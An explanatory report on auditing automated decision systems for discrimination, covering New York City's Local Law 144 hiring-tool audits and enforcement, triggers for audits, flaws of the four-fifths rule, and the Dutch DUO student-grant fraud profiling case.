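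Pooling data from several employers helps to detect a small gap that affects all of a vendor's customers. Publishing both the pooled result and the employer's own would reveal gaps of this kind as well as those specific to the employer. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. They also found identical results in different employers' reports, with no explanation. Reports on the vendor HireVue's tools, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably drew on some of the same analyses.

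If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no standards. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which cannot show how the tool scores real people. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

The median is a poor cut-off for tools that give scores, because employers rarely interview half of all applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1, which means parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and they are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report gaps across the whole range of scores.

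It is hard to tell from yearly audits whether a tool is getting better or worse, because old reports tend to disappear. Employers and auditors often overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The city keeps no public collection, so the researchers saved their own copies. They had to drop one report from the study because it disappeared before they had saved it properly. Of 25 reports from 2023, they could find a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Most audits also omitted the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

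Some companies made strong claims despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured "any biases" did not influence its screening, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

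### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The study could not establish that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such tools at all, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it or sent notices by email. Many may have decided that their tools fall outside the law, which its definition of a covered tool makes easy. Suppose two shops buy the same program to score CVs. The first gives the score 50 per cent of the weight in its decision, a written test 30 per cent and experience 20 per cent. The second gives the score 30 per cent, the test 40 per cent and experience 30 per cent. Only the first shop needs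 an audit, although a low score could keep an applicant from getting the job at either.

Outsiders cannot see these weights. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. An employer that ignores the law risks a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

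### Two complaints in two years

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received only two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, published an audit covering the same period and called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective".

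The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general hotline. Nine of their 12 calls never reached DCWP; DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the figure as 75 per cent. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in how the city enforces the law, because they work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

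Misdirected calls are only part of the explanation. On its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. But applicants who never received a notice are the least likely to know that the employer used one of these tools.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. These were not findings of discrimination, and the Comptroller did not establish that each was a violation. The comparison does not cover employers that published no audit.

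The difference seems to come from how thoroughly each agency looked. DCWP had a workbook for investigations and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither in these reviews. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does and that DCWP rarely tried to.

### What the city has changed since

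DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office, and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also refused to commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

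Those refusals matter most, because handling complaints better will achieve little if only one person a year complains. The department's position may have changed under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and predicts more complex investigations that rely on data. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. No penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public yet.

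The council is also considering an office of AI oversight within DCWP. New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would give that office an online complaints portal and have it recommend enforcement. A separate law, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Neither measure sets a pass mark for the yearly audit or creates a public collection of reports.

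### Audits by a government auditor

In the Comptroller's audit, unlike the audits that employers buy, the auditor chose what to examine, could question officials and published its criticism whether or not the department liked it. Some countries use auditors like this to examine algorithms directly.

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the government spends money and carries out policy, tested the algorithms against basic requirements it had already published. These covered responsibility for the system, the model and its data, privacy, and computer security. Only three of the nine met them all. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents could not independently verify whether its software judged passport photographs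 correctly, which could lead to discrimination.

A Local Law 144 audit would probably have missed both faults, because it reports selection rates without examining whether the organisation can check its own system. The Court of Audit also had a pass mark, so readers could tell which systems had failed. But it mostly examined safeguards. A system can meet every documentation and security requirement and still select one group twice as often as another, so someone still has to compare the outcomes.

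Nine systems are also a small part of what the government uses. When the court asked 70 Dutch government organisations about AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems. At nine systems every two years, the court would need about 96 years to examine all 433 once. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

Public auditors can usually only recommend changes, but they can return to check whether these were made. The New York State Comptroller did so in August and found that New York City had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on how its agencies should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*). The city still relied on agencies to report which tools they had. Its technology office replied, in a statement quoted by City & State (2026), that the latest annual list, from March, contained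 a record number of tools.

### What schedules catch and complaints miss

A scheduled audit doesn't depend on anyone suspecting discrimination. DCWP received only two complaints in two years. In the same period, researchers found 116 audits, about half of which had at least one ratio that warranted further examination.

The duty to publish may also discourage employers from using these tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided them even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because human recruiters may be biased too, and Local Law 144 does not require audits of their decisions.

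Complaints can reveal problems that scheduled audits leave out. An applicant with a disability might report that she could not complete a timed video test, a problem that an audit limited to race and sex would miss. She can also describe what happened to her, which may help explain the cause of a gap in a way that an impact ratio cannot.

Complaints can also arrive sooner than audits. Suppose an employer uses a tool to assess 100 men and 100 women a month, and it selects 30 of each until the end of September. In October the employer changes a setting, and the tool starts selecting only 18 women a month while still selecting 30 men. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates falls to 0.6, but an audit of the whole calendar year would count 324 women and 360 men, a ratio of 0.9. The full gap would not show until the following year's audit, more than a year after it opened. A complaint in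 October could prompt someone to check that month's figures, provided that the woman complaining knew about the tool and her complaint reached the right department.

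## What should trigger an audit?

A complaint, a measured gap between groups, a software update or an outside request should be enough to start a short check of a system's records if it raises reasonable suspicion. A full audit should need stronger evidence because it can occupy several people for months. Audits on fixed dates are still necessary to find discrimination that nobody suspects. The rules also have to leave an organisation better off if it looks for discrimination than if it avoids finding it, and many existing duties do the opposite.

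### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it is good at revealing | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credible complaint or press report | Harm that nobody thought to measure, sometimes with a clue to its cause | Harm to people who don't know about the system or are afraid to complain |
| Measured disparity | Gaps spread over many decisions that each look ordinary | Groups that are very small or that nobody records |
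| Change to the system or its use | Faults in an update, before they affect many people | Bias present from the start, and gradual changes in who applies |
| Fixed date | Discrimination that nobody suspects | Gaps that open just after an audit or average out over the year |
| Request from an equality body, court or auditor | Patterns across organisations, and systems that an organisation refuses to examine | Anything the outside body lacks the staff or powers to look for |

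A complaint is credible enough to act on if it identifies a decision that the organisation can find in its records and gives some reason to suspect unequal treatment. The person complaining should not have to provide statistics, because usually only the organisation has them.

Taken together, complaints can also roughly indicate how many people a system harms. Suppose members of one group complain 1.5 times as often as the average applicant. If unharmed members complain at the average rate and harmed members at twice that rate, a formula from Dai and colleagues implies that the system has harmed half the group. If harmed members complain at six times the average rate, the formula implies that it has harmed a tenth. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the calculation can justify examining the records but can't replace that examination.

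An organisation can check a software update for discrimination before it harms anyone. An office that retrains its model every week can't audit every version, but it can run the old and new versions on the same recent claims. Suppose it runs both on 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them from a minority, and the new version flags 100 more than the old one. About 20 of the extra flags would match the minority's share of claims. If 60 fall on the minority, somebody should find out why before the new version goes live. Using an old score for a new purpose should count as a change too.

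Some laws require audits on a fixed schedule. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). American lending regulators follow a more flexible schedule, inspecting lenders routinely whether or not they suspect discrimination. The EEOC, by contrast, depends almost entirely on individual complaints.

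For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about the effect of these inspections. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination. Interviewees said that examinations motivated this work more than private lawsuits did. The sample included no small lenders, and people may have described their own programmes generously. Routine inspection can end quickly when policy changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias in lending on statistical evidence alone, which in effect stopped its reviews of disparate impact.

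An organisation should not be able to decide whether an official request deserves an audit. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency rejected its inspectorate's finding in 2018 and kept using the model for seven more years. But a right to demand an audit is of little use to a body that does not know what to ask for. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that equality bodies and data protection authorities need both investigative powers and enough money to hire technical experts.

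### The arithmetic of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is the best-known numerical trigger. US agencies adopted it in 1978 to help them decide which employers to examine, and courts have generally refused to treat it as the test for discrimination, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The Labor Department office that oversaw federal contractors, OFCCP, explained how it used the rule in *Employee Selection Procedures*. When one group's selection rate was below 80 per cent of the highest group's, investigators looked for the part of the hiring process responsible, then asked for evidence that it was a valid way of choosing staff. OFCCP lost its authority over race and sex discrimination in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that granted it.

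It is sensible to use a ratio to open an inquiry, but the 0.8 threshold often flags the wrong cases. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the employer selects five men and three women. The women's selection rate is 0.6 of the men's, but selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8, which passes. Even if the employer ignored sex, chance would produce a gap of two or more between the numbers of men and women selected, in either direction, about 65 per cent of the time.

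Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67 at both firms, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated an adverse impact on men instead. The larger firm's figures are stronger evidence of a real difference, although chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

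With large numbers of applicants, the rule can miss serious gaps. If 100,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the system selects 50 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the rule. Yet the system has selected 5,000 fewer people from the second group, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

The rule works worst for rare harms such as fraud investigations. If an office investigates 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the first group is investigated twice as often, but the ratio of the shares left alone, 98 and 99 per cent, is 0.99. The office could investigate 20 per cent of the first group, 20 times the rate for the second, and still pass.

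An organisation that knows the threshold can also adjust its decisions just enough to meet it. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.78. If it instead rejects two of the selected men, the ratio rises to 0.81 without any woman benefiting.

The Code of Federal Regulations allows for some of these problems. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. But the same guidelines tell agencies to look first at the result of the whole selection process, and usually to leave its parts alone if that result looks fair. Suppose software forwards 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women to recruiters, who then hire 30 of each. Men and women are hired at the same overall rate, so agencies would normally not ask about the software, although 120 more women would have reached a recruiter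 if it had forwarded them at the same rate as men. However, the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a fair overall result is no defence for a discriminatory step in the process.

The guidelines are losing official support. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its regulations on 31 July 2026, after the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's own withdrawal was projected to take effect in January 2027. Apart from the politics, the rule's arithmetic is a good reason to replace it.

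### Combining size, certainty and numbers

A better trigger would measure the harmful outcome directly, such as rejection or investigation, and count the extra people affected. If group B has *n* members and the system harms a share *r*<sub>B</sub> of them, compared with *r*<sub>A</sub> of group A, then

$$\text{extra people harmed} = n\,(r_B - r_A)$$

A defensible rule would start a targeted audit when the gap between groups is unlikely to be due to chance and is also large. A gap would count as large if the harmful outcome is at least 1.25 times as common in one group as in another, or if the number of extra people harmed exceeds a limit the regulator has set in advance. The limit should be lower for more serious harms. It might be 100 people a year for a letter asking for documents and ten for a stopped payment. These numbers are political choices that can't be settled by statistics.

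The table applies the rule to the earlier examples, with a limit of 100 people.

| Case | Four-fifths rule | Could chance explain the gap? | Extra people harmed | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each group; 5 and 3 selected | Fails, 0.60 | Easily | 2 | Keep watching |
| 100 in each group; 30 and 20 selected | Fails, 0.67 | Possibly | 10 | Keep watching |
| 100,000 in each group; 50% and 45% selected | Passes, 0.90 | No | 5,000 | Audit |
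| 100,000 in each group; 2% and 1% investigated | Passes, 0.99 | No | 1,000 | Audit |

Requiring either size or numbers, rather than both, matters in the third case because rejection is only 1.1 times as common in the second group but affects thousands more people. A large organisation might object that almost any gap would then trigger an audit, but the test for chance rules out some of these audits. If an office investigates 20 per cent of ten million people in one group and 20.01 per cent of ten million in another, the difference is 1,000 people, but chance could easily produce it.

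If only 30 people from a group apply each year, even a severe disparity may take many years to meet the certainty requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations allows investigators to use evidence from a longer period, or from places that use the same procedure in similar circumstances. If that is not enough, somebody should read the individual files. A complaint from such a group should also lead to a check, even before there is a statistical result.

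### Suspicion or proof?

Suspicion of discrimination should be enough to trigger a first check, because the evidence is usually in the organisation's own records. If nobody could open those records without proof, systems that had never been examined would probably stay that way. An organisation might reasonably hesitate to give up staff time and risk its reputation, but acting on suspicion takes little time if the first check is small. Suppose each check takes two days and only one in ten finds a real problem. On average, the organisation would spend 20 days to find a fault that might otherwise harm hundreds of people a year.

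Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, give another reason to separate the trigger for an audit from its verdict. The results of a lending model depend partly on things the lender does not control, such as who applies and what happens to the economy. A regulator who punishes bad results alone may therefore punish a lender for bad luck. Gillis and colleagues describe "conditional scrutiny", in which bad results lead the regulator to check whether the organisation followed the rules for building the model. Results are easy to measure, so the regulator can keep the more demanding examination for cases that need it. However, people suffer the bad results before the regulator steps in, which is why Gillis and colleagues see particular value in inspecting models before launch.

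A missing safeguard can justify an audit even if nobody has measured a gap between groups. Some of the American cases that Chien and colleagues studied concerned algorithms alleged to use race or sex explicitly. Others, such as the case about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system, concerned poor performance or inadequate safeguards. If an organisation has never tested a system that stops people's benefits, an auditor has good reason to start there.

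Regulators should need more evidence for steps with more serious consequences. A plausible suspicion is enough to justify reading an organisation's records, but not fining it. Early checks could also stay confidential, which would reduce the harm to organisations that are wrongly suspected. Lending supervision is confidential, and Black and colleagues think this may encourage lenders to speak candidly. They also warn that it keeps researchers and the public from learning how well supervision works. A regulator could partly avoid this problem by publishing how many checks it opened and closed, and why, without naming the organisations.

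### The incentive not to look

Some duties begin only when an organisation knows about a problem, which can give it a reason not to look for one. The EU's AI Act will require employers to suspend a system when they have reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, and Colorado's repealed act would have required companies to report discrimination they discovered.

Suppose a check costs €10,000 and one system in ten has a discriminatory gap. A company that finds a gap has to spend €500,000 to suspend the system, report the gap and repair the fault. If the company does not check, an outsider has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the gap, and that discovery would cost the company €1 million. The first row of the table gives the average costs, and the other rows show the effect of different remedies.

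| Rule | Average cost of checking | Average cost of not checking |
|---|---|---|
| Duty begins with knowledge | €60,000 | €5,000 |
| Protection for self-reporting cuts the cost of a finding to €100,000 | €20,000 | €5,000 |
| The same protection, and outsiders discover 25 per cent of hidden gaps | €20,000 | €25,000 |
| No protection, but a certain fine of €100,000 for skipping the check | €60,000 | €105,000 |

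In this example, protecting companies that self-report is not enough, because a company that stays ignorant still runs little risk. A duty to test works better because a regulator can see a missing test more easily than a hidden gap. But the regulator needs to know which organisations use such systems, and New York City does not know which ones use them for hiring.

The interviews with lenders in Black and colleagues' study support a legal duty to test models for discrimination. One interviewee said that without the legal risk, the firm would not review its models at all. Another said that testing when the law doesn't require it can add to a firm's legal risk, because the firm may create evidence against itself. But the duty has to be specific. One lender often did no statistical testing of models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them. Other firms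 tested for race and sex but showed little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

A badly drafted duty to test for discrimination can also discourage organisations from collecting demographic data. Black and colleagues suggest that lenders may hesitate to collect it partly because the law requires them to test once they have it. The duty should therefore apply whether or not an organisation has the data, and the organisation should be free to choose a lawful way to get or estimate it.

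The American hiring guidelines let agencies infer that an employer's selection process had an adverse impact if the employer has not kept the required data and a group holds fewer of its jobs than the labour market would suggest. This usefully penalises employers for not keeping records. A benefits regulator could similarly presume that a suspicious gap is real if the benefits office has deleted the records needed to check it.

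Protection for self-reporting is still worth adding. US credit law keeps the results of some voluntary tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. But this protection does not cover an analysis of the lender's existing loan files, the usual way to check a model. Broader protection could reduce fines for organisations that report quickly, without taking away victims' right to compensation or helping organisations that knew of a problem and delayed reporting it.

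Amazon's experience shows why disclosing bias matters as well as fixing it. The company discovered that its tool for analysing CVs was biased against women and eventually shut it down, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. It told nobody outside the company, and the public learned of the bias a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

### False alarms and limited staff

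Monitoring more systems will produce more false alarms. Suppose a regulator oversees 500 systems, of which 25 discriminate. Its monitoring detects 80 per cent of those within a year and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others. The regulator will get 20 real alarms and about 24 false ones. If every alarm led to a full audit taking 60 staff days, the audits would take 2,640 staff days, or about a year's full-time work for 12 people.

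A short screening makes this manageable. Suppose it takes two days per alarm and dismisses 18 false alarms, along with one real case of discrimination. The regulator then spends 15 days on a targeted audit of each of the remaining 25 systems, and nine of them need a full audit. The total falls to about 1,000 days, less than a year's work for five people. Because screening can dismiss real cases, the regulator should keep the dismissed alarms on file and reopen them if new evidence arrives.

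The 5 per cent has to cover all the group comparisons for a system combined. If the regulator allowed a 5 per cent chance of error in each of ten independent comparisons per system, it would face about 190 false alarms a year instead of 24.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem at companies whose automatic monitors produce more alerts than staff can easily check. Lenders have limited time, so they rate each model's risk before testing it. Models that affect customers directly, such as those that approve loans or set prices, get the most thorough tests. A regulator could do the same, but it should occasionally pick a system rated low-risk at random to check whether the ratings are right.

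Near misses should be recorded too. If a developer notices before launch that an update would double the flags for one group, nobody has been harmed, but the same mistake may happen elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect such cases systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted scheme for doing so.

### A procedure in steps

The individual steps below have precedents in existing rules and research, but their order, the deadlines and most of the conditions for moving between steps are a new synthesis that nobody has tested. All deadlines are in working days.

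| Step | Deadline | When to take it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the records | 1 day after the trigger | Always | The AI Act's limits on altering evidence; the call by Brookings to keep deployed models and data for audits |
| Screening | 10 days after the trigger | Always | Triage of incidents in Sidhu and colleagues and of lending models in Black and colleagues |
| Targeted audit | 30 days after screening ends | The gap meets the combined rule, or the records do not dispel a specific suspicion | The search for the responsible component by OFCCP |
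| Full audit | Start within 10 days and finish within 90 | The cause is unclear, or may affect other groups or versions | Conditional scrutiny in Gillis and colleagues |
| Interim suspension | Decide within 2 days of strong evidence, then review every 30 days | Discrimination is probable and the harm is serious or hard to reverse | The employer's duty to suspend under the AI Act |

The organisation first freezes the evidence by copying the model, its settings, the inputs, the scores and the staff's decisions to a place where nobody can change them. This comes first because it takes little effort and may be useless if done late. The organisation can keep operating in the meantime. It then screens the case, checking only whether the suspicion is plausible, and records its reasons for closing the case or continuing.

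Suspension can happen at any stage. Before ordering it, the decision-maker has to consider what will replace the system, since stopping a benefits system altogether could delay everyone's payments. A previous version, random checks or a simpler rule may be less harmful, but each can discriminate too.

If an organisation misses a deadline without a good reason, the case should move to the next step under the regulator's control. Otherwise an organisation could avoid an audit by never finishing the screening.

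### A benefit-fraud case

Suppose a benefits office updates its fraud model on 1 July. In early October, an advice charity complains that the office investigated three of the charity's clients, all foreign nationals, shortly after they moved house. Each investigation stopped the client's payments for several weeks. The complaint is credible because it includes dates and suggests a possible cause, though three cases prove little.

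The next day, the office freezes both versions of the model and the related records. It already holds claimants' nationality because some benefits depend on it. Within ten days, an analyst compares the claims decided since the update.

| Claims since 1 July | Number | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | 4,000 | 560 | 14% |
| Citizens | 16,000 | 1,600 | 10% |

The impact ratio for people not investigated is 0.86/0.90, or 0.96, so the system easily passes the four-fifths rule. But foreign nationals are investigated 1.4 times as often, which means 160 extra people in three months. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The case meets the combined rule, so the office opens a targeted audit.

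The auditors run the old version on the same 20,000 claims. It flags 10 per cent of each group, so the gap came from the update and not from a change in who applied. They then remove the number of recent changes of address, an input that the update added, and the new version's flag rate for foreign nationals falls almost to 10 per cent.

The input might still be justified if it helped to find faulty claims. Investigators have finished 120 of the 160 extra cases and found six faulty claims, or 5 per cent. That is the same share as in the office's random checks, while 20 per cent of the claims flagged by the old version are faulty. Allowing for chance, the true share for the extra cases is unlikely to be above 11 per cent.

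Discrimination is now probable, and weeks without benefits can leave people unable to pay their rent. On day 25 the office suspends the new version and returns to the old one so it can keep checking for fraud. If it had waited for a full audit lasting 90 working days, it would have investigated about 220 more people unnecessarily.

A full audit is still needed. The auditors have not examined whether the address input also affected other groups, such as young people or women leaving violent partners, or whether investigators treated foreign nationals' cases differently after the model flagged them. The old version's equal flag rates do not prove it was fair, either.

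The office could have found the gap earlier by starting a betting test at the time of the update; the test would have taken less than three weeks on average. If the office had run both versions on past claims before 1 July, it could have found the gap before stopping anyone's payments.

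## How is an audit carried out after an incident, and by whom?

After an incident, auditors start from an allegation and examine the records to establish whether a system treated a group worse, at which stage, and whether the organisation can justify it. In one of the best-documented examples, a Dutch fraud check on student grants, the officials who chose whom to visit added more to the gap between groups than the algorithm did. Regulators have the strongest legal powers to audit, but much of the evidence in that case came from journalists and from a non-profit auditor hired by the agency under suspicion.

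### The fraud check on student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a grant for it, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, gave each recipient a risk score. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* sets out the formula:

$$\text{score} = E \times (D + R)$$

*E* depends on the type of education and ranges from 1.2 for basic vocational courses to 0.8 for university. *D* depends on the student's age and distance from their parents, and is highest for young students who live close by. *R* is a correction of up to 30 points for discrepancies in age records.

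Two 19-year-olds who each live eight kilometres from their parents, with no correction, both have a *D* of 65. The one on a basic vocational course scores 65 × 1.2 = 78, and the one at university scores 65 × 0.8 = 52. DUO treated any score of 60 or more as high risk, so it would class only the vocational student that way. Officials then worked through the list and chose students for a home visit by an outside firm. If DUO concluded from the visit that a student did not live at the address, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

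In June 2023 journalists who had asked students' lawyers about these cases reported that 367 of the 376 students had a migration background. The education minister stopped the selection process immediately, and DUO switched to random checks.

### Defining the allegation and the legal test

The journalists' figure was a good reason to investigate, but it did not measure discrimination, because students who hire lawyers may differ from the others DUO checked. An auditor has to turn such a figure into questions that can be answered from records. Here, the questions were whether DUO checked students with a migration background more often and, if so, whether it could justify the criteria that led to this.

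Choosing the wrong legal test can end an inquiry too early. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first report by the non-profit DUO hired, DUO examined its own model in 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal. DUO checked for direct discrimination and found none, because the formula did not use origin. It seems not to have considered indirect discrimination, which was the actual problem.

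Under EU law, an organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim, so the dispute was about the means. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover type of education. Auditors therefore had to show that the higher scores of vocational students put people of a particular origin at a disadvantage.

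The auditor's assignment matters as much as the legal test. DUO asked Algorithm Audit to examine the profile and measure bias, but not to decide whether the profile was lawful. Algorithm Audit judged DUO's work by 2023 standards, although DUO designed the profile in 2010. Those standards are useful for designing a better check, but Algorithm Audit acknowledged that they would be too strict for deciding who was to blame.

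### Preserving records and rebuilding decisions

The first practical step is to freeze the records and the model version. In DUO's case this came late, when the profile was 13 years old and some documents no longer existed. Algorithm Audit repeatedly read what DUO had supplied and asked for more. It eventually received over 125 documents but could not tell whether it had seen everything. It also held two workshops with staff who had worked on the checks, and agreed not to name or quote them so that they could speak freely.

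This may have affected its findings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone at DUO had been aware of the risk of unequal treatment. But according to a report quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, people already knew in 2010 that DUO's staff mainly chose vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits. An auditor who relies on the client's documents and on group discussions with its staff can easily miss such evidence.

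The files DUO first supplied also contained the wrong data. They were supposed to hold records for 1 January 2014 and 1 January 2019, but they included records from 2013 and 2018 as well. Algorithm Audit had to redo its analysis because the mistake came to light in February 2024, after it had published an earlier version of its report. Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing the totals with figures produced for another purpose, such as the number of grants in the agency's annual accounts.

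The auditor then recalculates past decisions. This was easy for DUO's scores, because anyone with the formula and a student's details can calculate them. It is harder with a machine-learning model. Chien and colleagues, who studied 15 American enforcement actions, warn that investigators may have to reconstruct an old version from fragments of code and deployment logs, and that there is no systematic method for this. A sensible check is to run the rebuilt model on 1,000 old cases and compare the results with the recorded scores. If 50 differ, the auditor may have the wrong version, or staff may have changed scores by hand.

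Algorithm Audit had the most difficulty reconstructing how DUO officials had carried out the manual selection, since they had instructions but no uniform procedure.

### Measuring each stage

DUO did not record students' migration background, so Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's records to its own data on origin. According to a letter to parliament from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), neither the first audit nor a parallel investigation by the accounting firm PwC had these data. The data arrived in May 2024, more than ten months after the journalists' reports, as totals for 1,401 groups of students.

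Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to follow the 2014 grant recipients through the process. A student has a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
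| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The formula rated these students high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. But officials selected them for a visit 6.2 times as often. These students were also three times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

The audit's figures allow an estimate of how much each stage contributed. If officials had chosen the same share of each group within the high, low and unknown risk categories, students with a non-European background would have been selected about 1.7 times as often as all other students. They were actually selected about 6 times as often. Officials looked at the highest scores first, so differences in scores within the high-risk category could explain part of the gap. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because these students made up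 only 43.5 per cent of even the very highest risk category, but 73.9 per cent of the students officials chose from the two high-risk categories combined.

An auditor who examined only the algorithm in 2019 might have concluded that there was no problem. It rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, partly because DUO often had no address for the parents of refugees and other migrants and gave these students an "unknown" score. But officials selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

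One result seems to support DUO. In 2014, about 60 per cent of visits to students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with about 17 per cent of visits to other students. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mainly to excessive checking, but that does not explain why a larger share of visits found misuse.

Misuse may have been more common among the students selected from this group, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The available data cannot show which, because Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits for bias and its random samples were too small to compare misuse by origin. According to Erasmus Magazine, DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports years earlier. The visit results are therefore weak evidence that the selection was fair. An auditor could test the inspectors' judgement by removing names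 from old visit reports and asking new assessors to decide the cases again.

### Testing whether the criteria are justified

DUO called the process effective because, by its figures, 38.9 per cent of the students selected in 2014 had misused the grant, compared with 3.6 per cent of a random sample. These figures do not show that each criterion helped, since officials' own research or the distance criterion alone might have produced most of the difference.

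Algorithm Audit tested the criteria separately on random samples of 387 students from 2014 and 293 from 2017. It found no significant differences in misuse between age groups. Differences between types of education were significant in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance was more consistently linked to misuse, though only for certain distances. The samples also did not support dividing students into six risk categories instead of two.

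These samples are too small to show that age and education were useless. With misuse rates of 3.6 and 3.8 per cent, they together contained only about 25 cases of misuse. If 6 per cent of vocational students misused the grant and 3 per cent of other students did, an auditor would need roughly 750 people from each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Algorithm Audit itself says that a larger sample might change the result.

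But DUO had to justify the criteria, and it had little evidence for them. Staff had chosen them largely from experience and common sense, and had set the weights using data on 934 students without documenting how those students were selected. If staff had picked the students by hand, any bias in their choices could have passed into the formula. An organisation that wants to use a criterion like this should collect the evidence beforehand, when it can still take a large enough random sample.

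### Searching for the cause

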